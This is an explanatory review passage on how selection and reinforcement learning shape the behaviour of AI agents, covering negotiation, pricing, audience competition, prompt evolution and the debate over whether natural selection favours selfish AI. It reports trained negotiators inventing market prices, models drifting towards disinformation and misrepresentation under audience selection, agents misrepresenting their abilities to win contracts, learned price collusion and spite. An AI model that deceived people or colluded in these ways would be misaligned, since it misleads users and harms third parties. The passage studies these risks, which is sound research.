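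One project can combine several of these processes. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a small language model six kinds of negotiation. In one experiment, they taught these one after another and tested a saved version every 20 training steps. They started each new stage from the version with the best average score on everything taught so far. A version that excelled at the latest task could therefore be passed over because it had forgotten an earlier one.

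### From reinforcement to the replicator equation

In 1997 the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed that a simple learner behaves, on average, like a whole population under the replicator dynamics. Suppose the learner chooses action A with probability p and action B otherwise, and that the actions pay a and b, both between 0 and 1. After choosing A, it moves p a fraction a of the way towards 1. After choosing B, it moves p a fraction b of the way towards 0. The average change in p is

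p × a(1 − p) − (1 − p) × bp = p(1 − p)(a − b).

This is the replicator equation for two strategies, with the probability of an action in place of a strategy's share of the population. If the learner takes small enough steps, luck averages out and p stays close to the path the equation predicts, at least for a while.

Modern systems usually give each action a score and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, which for two actions is

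p = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, choosing A widens the gap between the scores by 2ηa(1 − p), where η is the learning rate, and choosing B narrows it by 2ηbp. On average the gap therefore grows by 2ηp(1 − p)(a − b). A small change in the gap changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the average change in p is about

2η × [p(1 − p)]² × (a − b).

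The better action still gains, but the squared term makes rare actions spread slowly. An action that starts at 1 per cent takes about twelve times as long to reach 50 per cent as it would under the replicator equation with the same learning rate. In 2020 Daniel Hennes and colleagues proposed neural replicator dynamics, a method that removes the extra factor. It adjusts each action's score by the difference between that action's payoff and the average, however rarely the system chooses it.

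The equation describes a learner with separate scores for each situation. A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so a reward in one can change what it does in another. When Hua and colleagues trained their model to haggle over second-hand goods, its score in a different price negotiation rose from 0.17 to 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they trained it to schedule meetings, its haggling score fell from 0.32 to 0.17. In the ultimatum game, payoffs do not affect a responder's plans for offers that nobody makes, so those plans can drift. In a network, rewards from other situations can push such plans in one direction.

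Training can also fail because the model rarely or never tries a good action. Before training, Hua and colleagues' model opened below its own target price in only 3 per cent of haggling games, and reinforcement learning alone did not improve its results. After learning to imitate examples of harder bargaining, it opened below its target in 71 per cent of games, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 78 per cent. As in Alchian's account of firms, selection could favour hard bargaining only once the model had begun to try it.

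### Strategies fitted to the training partner

An AI system's reward in a game depends on its partner, so training favours strategies that work with the partners it trains with. In self-play, these are copies or earlier versions of the system. Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer and colleagues illustrated the risk that such strategies may fail with new partners in 2020, using a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. Each player gets 1 if both choose the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if both choose the tenth, and nothing otherwise.

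A system that trains with its own copy usually settles on one of the first nine levers and earns 1. Two systems from separate training runs have a one-in-nine chance of choosing the same lever, so they average about 1/9 when paired. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, randomly relabels the equivalent levers for the partner during training. Choosing any of the first nine then earns 1/9 on average, so the system learns to choose the tenth.

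In the cooperative card game Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, systems trained by self-play scored about 24 when paired with themselves but less than 3 when paired with systems from other training runs. Other-play raised the score between systems from different runs to about 15. The method requires the designer to know which labels are interchangeable, and these are harder to specify for a negotiation in ordinary language than for a row of levers.

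Training can also fit language models to particular partners. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained language models of four sizes as sellers against two of OpenAI's GPT models, then tested them against a newer GPT model and Claude Sonnet 5, which is from a different developer. The smallest seller, when trained at ten times the basic learning rate, improved overall but scored 0.175 higher against the GPT buyer than against Claude. For the other sellers of that size, including the untrained one, the difference was between 0.03 and 0.08. The experiment had only one training run per seller and one test buyer from each model family, so it cannot show whether the gap was due to the family or the individual model.

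Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, kept the training partner fixed, partly because two models that learn together may settle into a degenerate equilibrium. But a best response to a fixed partner is part of a Nash equilibrium only if the partner is also playing a best response. The position paper *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that the more a deployed system exploits a regularity in others' behaviour, the more reason those others have to change it. Success against a fixed partner is therefore weak evidence of how a strategy will do once its partners adapt.

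### Learning to keep prices high

Two systems that learn together can also settle on a convention that benefits both at others' expense. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated pricing algorithms that had no instructions to collude and could not communicate. Each algorithm estimated the long-run value of every price it could charge, given the prices both had charged in the previous period, and updated its estimates from its own profits. After hundreds of thousands of periods, the algorithms typically captured 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have earned.

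Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices high by forcing one algorithm to undercut the other. The second algorithm responded by cutting its own price, and both then returned to the high price over several periods. The undercutting was unprofitable, so the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts as well as to set a high price. In 2023, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued that apparent collusion can instead come from too little exploration, because algorithms that stop experimenting too early may never discover that a lower price would be more profitable.

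Language models can charge high prices without being trained on the market. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more. Their parameters did not change during the experiment, so training on rewards from this market cannot explain the prices.

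### What trained negotiators learn to do

In 2026 several groups trained language models to bargain for reward. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer on 802 products from Amazon. The seller was a copy of the untrained model that could not sell below its cost. If the two made a deal, the buyer's reward was the share it captured of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. The reward was 0 if the negotiation failed and −1 if the buyer offered more than its budget.

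At first the buyer made opening offers close to its budget. It soon learned to open much lower, which increased its share until, after about a dozen rounds of training, many negotiations began to end in deadlock. It then learned to combine low opening offers with persuasion and concessions. The period of deadlock resembles the spread of greedy claims in the demand game, except that this buyer could learn to persuade the seller.

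Hua and colleagues report in more detail which tactics their training reinforced.

| Behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Haggling games in which the buyer opens below its target price | 3% | 78% |
| Average opening offer in the second price game, as a share of the most the buyer would pay | 96% | 36% |
| Messages in job negotiations with firm language such as "final offer" | 2% | 43% |

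After the imitation stage, the share of haggling messages that revealed the buyer's target price fell from 53 to 1 per cent, while the share that cited market prices rose from 4 to 30 per cent. The model had no data on market prices, so it invented some of the prices it cited. Reinforcement learning then made its concessions slower and its language firmer. The trained buyer was less rigid than a committed type, since its fourth offer was on average almost exactly its target price.

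A trained negotiator's gains may come from its partner's losses. Tabacof and Joglekar used contracts with seven to ten terms, so both sides could benefit by conceding the terms that mattered less to them. At the basic learning rate, the buyers lost about 90 per cent of what the two larger sellers gained from training. At three times that rate, they lost only about half, so the total value of the deals rose. The reward was the same in both cases and depended only on the seller's own result, so the reward alone did not determine whether training produced better deals or just divided the value differently.

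Bergemann and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also make a model a softer negotiator. They first trained models to imitate a stronger model's negotiations, which raised the smaller model's share of the gains as a buyer from 22 to 41 per cent. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then lowered that share to 20 per cent.

The larger model's results show why this can happen. As a seller, it reached a deal in 49 per cent of feasible cases after imitation and 99 per cent after reinforcement learning. Imitation raised the models' shares of the gains by at most 40 points, so this seller captured at most 79 per cent of the gains when it reached a deal, or 39 per cent counting failed negotiations as zero. After reinforcement learning it captured 40 per cent on the same measure, so giving way was rewarded at least as well as holding out.

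The reward also failed to discourage some bad deals, because it gave nothing for surplus whether a model sensibly walked away or accepted a loss. When no profitable deal existed, the smaller seller, facing a model it had not trained against, struck a deal 0.25 per cent of the time after imitation and 6.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues' experiment gave such deals a negative reward, which made walking away the better choice.

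### Models that compete for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for customers, voters and social media users. Their training method is a clear case of selection. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that the majority preferred and discarded the other. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

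We can work out how this method spreads a trait. Suppose a share p of the messages contains a false claim, and such messages beat honest ones with probability w. If the model learns to reproduce the mix of winning messages, the share after one round is

p² + 2p(1 − p)w = p + p(1 − p)(2w − 1).

The increase in the share of false claims has the same form as the replicator equation, with 2w − 1 as the payoff gap, where w is the fraction of comparisons with honest messages that false claims win. False claims spread whenever w is more than one half, whether or not anyone wants them. If they make up 1 per cent of messages and win 60 per cent of these comparisons, their share rises to about 1.2 per cent after one round.

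El and Zou trained two models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, and instructed them to stay truthful. They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items in each field and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table gives the results for training with text feedback. The third column shows how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50 per cent.

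| Field | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Harmful content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
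| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The percentage changes that El and Zou emphasise can make small differences look large. Misrepresentation by Qwen rose by 40 per cent, for example, but that was from about nine sales pitches to thirteen. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deception, although these figures come from different versions of the training. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose much more, from about 17 posts to 49, but Llama's fell.

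When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, populist rhetoric and misrepresentation again increased on average. Election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The audience therefore affects which harmful traits spread. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they only compared pitches, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise false claims if they discovered them.

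Training a model on its own messages might change its behaviour even if the messages were chosen at random, so a comparison with untrained models does not prove that the audience's choices caused the harm either. Such a change would be mutation bias, a shift in traits caused by how copies vary rather than by which copies succeed. A third set of models, trained on randomly chosen messages, would separate the two explanations.

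### Rewarding agents for beating others

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* argues that rewarding agents for how well they do relative to others could select for spite, which it defines as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences. If developers keep whichever agent has the highest score, an agent can improve its chances of being kept by lowering the others' scores. A motive to harm others would then reliably lead to rewarded behaviour.

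If each firm's reward in the earlier duopoly is its own profit minus its rival's, the price falls to zero, as it did when only two firms competed to survive. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms, which learned from their own profits alone, kept prices high. Relative rewards would benefit customers in this market, but in a negotiation over a prize they can make both sides worse off. An agent that gets 40 per cent of the prize earns 0.4 if only its own share counts, but 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 if developers subtract its partner's share. It would then do better to refuse the deal and earn 0, which leaves both sides with nothing.

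Relative rewards create a pressure towards spite only if agents can affect the results of those they are compared with. Liu and colleagues, Bergemann and colleagues, and Tabacof and Joglekar all compared the reward from each negotiation with the average from other attempts at the same scenario. These attempts took place separately, so a model could not improve its relative score by spoiling the others.

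The Center on Long-Term Risk describes three other ways training could produce spite. Spite might work as a commitment that makes others give way, as it did for the spiteful manager. A model might also learn it from people who retaliate even when doing so harms them, or overgeneralise from situations in which punishment is useful. Training would not correct an overly harsh threat that the agent never had to carry out.

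This argument is theoretical, and the experiments with trained negotiators offer little evidence for or against it. Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers left buyers worse off, but by taking more for themselves. Researchers could test the argument better by offering a trained model 40 per cent of a prize in a single negotiation, where refusal brings no later advantage. A selfish model would accept, while one that put equal weight on its own gain and its partner's loss would refuse.

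The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that developers select agents on absolute scores and replace zero-sum games in training with other tasks that teach the same skills. It also sees a possible drawback, because others may offer worse deals to a system they know is less willing to harm them. Developers may still want their systems to punish uncooperative behaviour, so they would need a way to distinguish useful punishment from spite.

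## Experiments on selection among AI agents

Two agents built on the same model can behave differently because they have different instructions. People who run agents can copy the instructions of the successful ones and drop the rest, which is selection without any training. Some researchers run this selection themselves. They let agents work or play, remove those that do badly, and make new agents from the others. Other researchers measure how well each kind of agent does against every other kind and compute which kinds would spread. The second method takes fewer resources, but it assumes that each kind will keep behaving as it did when the researchers measured it, and it cannot produce a kind that nobody measured.

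### A market that selects instructions

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) applied selection to populations of 20 agents. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives with each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers.

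Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but the agent paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace it, Pilgrim and colleagues picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation. In a neutral condition without money, they replaced two random agents each round with rewritten copies of other random agents. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

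| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The payment rules put the first agents under heavy pressure. With fines, an agent that is right 37 per cent of the time loses an average of 215 units a round and lasts about five rounds. An agent needs an accuracy of 80 per cent to break even. With token charges, an agent breaks even if it writes 100 tokens. The average agent in that market was still losing 60 units a round at the end, so bankruptcies continued at about two a round, compared with 0.74 in the market with fines. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

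The surviving prompts in the market with fines included phrases such as "Double-check your calculations", and those in the market with token charges included "You are a silent calculator". No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have planned this. The market selected among agents that, like Alchian's travellers from Chicago, differed in ways that happened to matter.

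### Traits that change together

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though the market did not directly reward or penalize it. Biologists use the term "correlated traits" for characteristics that change together under selection because they share an underlying cause. For example, dog breeders who selected pugs for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

A short calculation shows how this works. Suppose the number of copies an agent leaves, w, falls in a straight line as it uses more tokens, so that w = c − s × tokens, where c and s are positive constants. If the copies are faithful, the average of any trait z changes in one generation by

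cov(w, z) / w̄ = −s × cov(tokens, z) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average of w, and cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Accuracy does not appear in the formula for w, but it falls anyway if agents that use more tokens tend to be more accurate.

In the experiment, agents that used more tokens were much more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82 between accuracy and token use across all 1,751 agents. The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral condition, where selection could not have produced it. The likely reason is that models do better at arithmetic when they write out their working, and Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off the model's separate reasoning before answering. The correlation therefore comes from the model and the task. If a task needed no written working, a charge for tokens might do little harm to accuracy.

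Pilgrim and colleagues chose this example because the link between working and accuracy was already known. An operator who selects agents for some other trait may not know what else will change with it.

### What rewriting does without selection

The neutral condition tests for mutation bias, which El and Zou's experiments on models that compete for an audience could not rule out. Accuracy rose by 29 points in this condition, although success did not affect which prompts the experimenters copied. A model that rewrites a prompt may tend to add instructions, and longer instructions may lead to more careful work. At face value, the neutral result would account for about half of the 57-point rise in the market with fines.

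Ten runs are too few to be sure that the rise in accuracy in the neutral condition was not due to chance. The rise was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.04), but not after correcting for the paper's twelve tests (p = 0.12). Pilgrim and colleagues compared each market's last round with the neutral one and could attribute three differences to selection: accuracy was higher with fines, and both accuracy and token use were lower with token charges. They could not attribute the greater token use with fines to selection, because the neutral agents also wrote more by the end.

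Mutation bias also complicates the experiment that started much of this research. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had agents play a donor game, in which one agent gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. Agents could see how their partners had recently behaved. The richer half of each generation survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and ended up richer. Agents based on Gemini 1.5 Flash did not reliably do so, and those based on GPT-4o became less generous. The Claude agents did even better when they could spend resources to punish others. Results also differed considerably between runs with the same model, which suggests that early events mattered.

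Vallinder and Hughes ran real selection, but without a neutral condition. They acknowledge that their design cannot rule out that the changes came from the way new agents wrote their strategies. For example, Claude might write a slightly more generous strategy than the ones it reads, regardless of which agents wrote them. Their agents also knew the rules of the game, so they could reason about which strategies would succeed, whereas the agents in the arithmetic market could not.

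### Why large groups end up selfish

In the arithmetic market, no agent's answer affected another agent's earnings, so that experiment did not test strategy. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied three games in which each player's choice affects the others. Each game lasts 20 rounds, and players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

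- In the public goods game, each player keeps 1 unit or contributes it. Everyone gets an equal share of twice the total contributions.
- In the collective risk game, everyone gets 2 units if at least half the players contribute. Players who do not contribute get 1 more.
- In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows. A player can take twice as much as is sustainable, but this leaves less for later rounds.

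Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies with either a collective attitude (words such as "altruistic") or a selfish one (words such as "opportunistic"). The models then turned their strategies into programs, 512 for each combination of model, attitude and game. Willis and colleagues simulated selection using these fixed programs, without further input from the models.

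The simulation has 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, each user plays four games, looks at another randomly chosen user, and may copy that user's model and attitude by the imitation rule from the first section. A user who copies draws a new program of the same kind instead of taking the other user's program. The selection intensity is 1 and payoffs run from 0 to 1, so a user copies someone whose payoff is 0.1 higher with a probability of only 0.525. Even so, selection should outweigh luck, because the population size times the selection intensity times the payoff gap is about 51, far above 1.

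The table shows the last 100 of 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is the players' total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible total (0 per cent) to the highest (100 per cent).

| Game | Users with a collective attitude, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Users with a collective attitude, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
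| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The 23 per cent in the collective risk game is as bad a result as a population of defectors could get. If nobody in a group of 64 contributes, welfare is about 24 per cent. The lowest possible total occurs when contributions fall one short of the threshold, because many players then contribute without any benefit.

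Group size matters partly because a player in a small group bears more of the consequences of its own choice. A player who contributes one unit to the public good gets back half a unit in a group of 4, but only 0.03 units in a group of 64. If one player overharvests a full stock while the others hold back, the next round's stock is 16 per cent smaller with 4 players and less than 1 per cent smaller with 64.

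Even in a group of 4, a player who contributes a unit gets back less than a unit, so this alone cannot explain why collective attitudes survive. Many of the programs cooperate only if others do. In the public goods game, Gemini's collective strategies were closest to a rule of cooperating only if all three other players had cooperated in the last round. Four players who use this rule and start by cooperating earn 40 units each over 20 rounds. If a player who never contributes joins three of them, the three stop cooperating after the first round. She earns 2.5 units in that round and 1 in each later round, a total of 21.5, which is less than she would have earned by following the rule.

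In a group of 64, this strict rule would almost never sustain cooperation, since a single defector would end it for everybody. A more tolerant rule, such as cooperating if at least half the others did, would sustain cooperation, but a lone defector would then earn 2.97 a round while everyone else earned slightly less than 2. Players cannot punish a particular defector, because they never learn who defected.

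Willis and colleagues suggest group selection as another explanation. If half the users have a collective attitude, all three of a user's partners in a group of four will be collective one time in eight, but all 63 partners in a group of 64 practically never will be. Groups made up entirely of collective users may do so well that others copy them. But a selfish user is just as likely to meet three collective partners, so these chance groupings help the collective attitude only if a selfish user would do worse in them than a collective one, as she does when the others' cooperation is conditional. The results hardly changed when each user played 16 games per generation instead of 4, which averages out chance groupings, so it is less likely that they were decisive.

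Agents instructed to be selfish do not always behave destructively. In small groups, the common resource game reached 91 per cent of possible welfare although 44 per cent of users had selfish attitudes. Most of these users had chosen Gemini, whose selfish strategies preserved the stock in groups of 4. In the other two games, most users in large groups came to use GPT's selfish strategies (65 per cent in one game and 80 per cent in the other).

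Willis and colleagues varied the selection intensity from 0.25 to 4 and still found that larger groups did worse. Their users choose models only by payoff, not out of loyalty or to avoid the trouble of switching. The agents also cannot talk, build reputations or make agreements, all of which people use to sustain cooperation.

### Agreements that make cooperation pay

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that do have such means. They used six models or settings, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, and four social dilemmas with two or three players. They told every agent to maximise its own points. They measured the payoffs for every combination of players and used the replicator dynamics to compute how a population that started with equal shares of the six would change over 1,000 steps.

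The table gives the average payoff across the four games, rescaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After computed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game, no help | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated game with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the single game, selection removes what little cooperation there is. GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperates, dies out because the others exploit it. With any of the three arrangements, selection raises the share of cooperative outcomes to 90 to 100 per cent.

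The prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval* shows why. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. In the repeated version, each round has an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. The table compares an agent that always defects with a reciprocator, which starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move.

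| Own strategy | Partner reciprocates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocate | 10 | 4 |
| Always defect | 7 | 5 |

Reciprocators earn more than defectors when they make up over a quarter of the population and less when they make up under a quarter, so selection favours cooperation only from some starting points. Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all their arrangements, and their main calculation starts only from equal shares of each model. A population that starts with too few reciprocators could move towards defection instead.

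A mediator, a third party that chooses for any player who delegates to it, can remove this threshold if everyone can read its plan. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate and defects otherwise. Delegating then earns 2 with a partner who delegates and 1 with a partner who defects, while defecting earns 1 in both cases. Delegating never earns less than defecting, so it can spread even when few players delegate. A contract can have a similar effect through payments. If anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2, the defector ends up with only 1 and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating then earns more than defecting whatever the partner does.

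The agents had to propose and vote on the mediators and contracts themselves, so these results depend partly on the models' ability to design good ones. They also depend on somebody enforcing the contract or following the mediator's plan. Repetition requires no such authority, which makes its result more surprising.

Tewolde and colleagues could not compute selection for the arrangement closest to the large anonymous groups of Willis and colleagues, in which agents changed partners every round and saw only a record of each new partner's past behaviour. An agent's results depended on a changing set of partners, so they could not reduce those results to a payoff table. Average payoffs in this arrangement were only 0.32, and they fell to 0.23 when the record also covered the partner's earlier partners. Tewolde and colleagues also played each combination of models only three times, so their averages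 over many games are more reliable than any single entry in the table.

An agent's success in the initial population is a poor predictor of its survival. In the three-player public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff in the initial equal mix but the second-lowest by the end, as the population changed.

### Agents that read each other's programs

Another way to support cooperation is to let agents see how their partners will decide. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), agents based on Kimi K2 submitted programs that could read the opponent's program before choosing a move. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Pairs played ten games in a row and could rewrite their programs after each.

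Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then computed the replicator dynamics from a table of the three types' average payoffs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population was stable, and so was an all-deceptive one. In the coin game, in which players move around a grid and can collect coins at each other's expense, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome again depends on the starting population. The types are also named for the agents' instructions, and a payoff table does not show how much a population of deceptive agents would actually deceive. In the matches, the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. After the first game, programs also relied less on the opponent's code and more on the history of play, so reading code may not be what sustained cooperation.

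Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because simple reciprocal rules work well there and are easy to program. Rules for sharing coins on a grid are harder to write. An arrangement that supports cooperation in theory may therefore fail if the agents cannot carry out the required strategy.

### Differences between developers' models

How a population evolves depends on the strategies it starts with, so the choice of model that writes them can matter as much as the rules of the game. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and turned them into programs. He then simulated a Moran process on populations of 12. At each step, one agent is copied, with higher-payoff agents more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaces a random agent. This repeats until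 all agents are alike. If payoffs had no effect, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its initial share.

When each attitude started with four agents, the aggressive one took over in 2 to 27 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the wording of the request, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. When eight of the twelve agents started as aggressive, that attitude took over in 12 to 65 per cent of runs, still below the 67 per cent expected by chance. Adding a 10 per cent chance that each move would be accidentally reversed raised this range to 52 to 77 per cent. Accidental defections set off retaliation between cooperative agents, which reduces their advantage.

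Two patterns help explain the differences between models. First, aggressive strategies that never relent earn little because their opponents retaliate. The ones GPT-5.4 Mini wrote when asked directly earned less than half as much as its cooperative strategies and took over in only 2 per cent of balanced runs. Second, when models criticised and revised their own strategies, the aggressive ones became more effective relative to the cooperative ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the aggressive strategies' share of takeovers rose from 2 to 23 per cent.

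Zúñiga Bolívar emphasises that the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and wording. This count could easily have been different, because cooperative and neutral strategies nearly always cooperate with each other and earn almost the same, so which of them wins is largely a matter of chance. With Claude's default strategies, the two each won 49 per cent of runs. The finding that aggression rarely takes over is more robust.

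Each developer's own model had turned its strategies into code, so differences in programming skill could have affected the comparison. A follow-up, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), used one model to write all the programs for strategies from four Chinese developers. With the default wording and a balanced start, aggressive agents took over in 1 per cent of runs with Qwen3-Max and 9 per cent with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average was 5 per cent for both the Chinese and the Western models, so on this measure the individual developer mattered more than the country.

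These results look more hopeful than those of Willis and colleagues, although both studies simulate selection among programs written by recent models. The number of players is a likely reason for the difference. An agent in a two-player game of 1,000 rounds can retaliate against the opponent who defected, while an agent in a group of 64 can retaliate only by withdrawing its cooperation from everyone.

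### When the units change the behaviour

All the computed results rely on payoffs measured under particular conditions. One of those conditions, the scale of the payoffs, should in theory be irrelevant. Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number λ leaves the best responses and equilibria unchanged, and the replicator dynamics follows the same path at a different speed. Under the imitation rule, however, λ matters because it changes the payoff gap, so multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying the selection intensity by ten.

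Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, found that the payoff scale λ also affects how language models play. They had five models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, in five languages and at ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27 per cent of its decisions at one scale and 91 per cent at another, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rate varied only between 37 and 45 per cent. The models did not all respond in the same direction, so an average across them does not represent any single model well.

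Instructions could also have the opposite of their intended effect. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. On average, Grok and Qwen did so at the larger scales too. A user who copies a successful agent's instruction may therefore get different behaviour if the stakes or language of the user's task differ.

Han and colleagues computed selection among four textbook strategies, but not among the models, and found that larger payoffs made permanent defection more common. Among the models taken together, behaviour that resembled permanent defection became less common as payoffs grew. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a payoff table measured at one scale and multiplied by a constant describes the same agents at another scale. The comparison does not rule out that selection would spread defection among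 language models.

### Whether AI systems will evolve outside the laboratory

In every experiment so far, the researchers decided which agents would copy which. Whether similar selection will occur among AI systems in general use is disputed. Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that it will. He says the conditions for selection are likely to hold because AI systems differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and the more successful ones spread. He expects competition to favour systems that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power, since companies and militaries that hold back will lose ground to those that don't. Such systems would be selfish in the biological sense, spreading at others' expense whatever their designers intended.

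Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry (2026) also warn in *Evolvable AI* of a possible new major transition in evolution, the biologists' term for a change on the scale of the origin of multicellular life.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025), in *The selfish machine?*, accept that AI development may meet a minimal definition of natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders choose which animals reproduce and have often favoured docile ones. Developers and customers can likewise favour obedient AI systems, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection among AI systems could be very dangerous if the systems went feral, reproducing without human supervision. Boudry (2026) repeats the comparison with domestication in a reply to Müller and colleagues, arguing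 that evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat. They answered that the threat is too grave to leave to intuition.

Like Boudry, the economist Tyler Cowen argued in March 2026 that consumer choice selects for fairly benign traits, because people will not keep paying for an assistant that cheats or insults them.

The arithmetic market supports part of each side's case. Selection occurred without the agents reproducing autonomously or having ambitions, because bankruptcies and copied prompts were enough. Pilgrim and colleagues note that companies do something similar when they try out prompts, drop those that perform badly and copy the rest. However, the market produced accurate agents when it penalised errors, as a breeder would hope, and agents that used few tokens and were nearly always wrong when it charged for tokens and nobody checked the answers. Domestication protects people against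 the faults they check for, but selecting for one trait can also bring in other faults correlated with it.

Consumer choice has the same limit when buyers cannot judge what they are buying. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Zonghao Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they went. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Each agent revised itself, so this was not selection in a population, but customers who copied or rehired the winners would have spread the same trait.

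Cowen's argument has a second limit, which applies even when consumers are well informed. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, users copy agents that serve their owners well, and consumer choice would reward the same agents. In large groups, these agents leave burdens to everyone else. Cowen's argument therefore gives a reason to expect AI systems to treat their own users well, but much less reason to expect them to treat third parties well, unless those parties can refuse to deal with them or hold their owners to an agreement.

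The dispute is therefore partly about how often people in real deployments copy agents based on their results, what they measure when they do, and how much they check afterwards. Laboratory experiments cannot establish these facts. On present evidence, Boudry and Friederich are right that selection need not favour selfish AI, but human control over the copying does not by itself prevent selection from doing so.

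## Bargaining between agents with no history of selection

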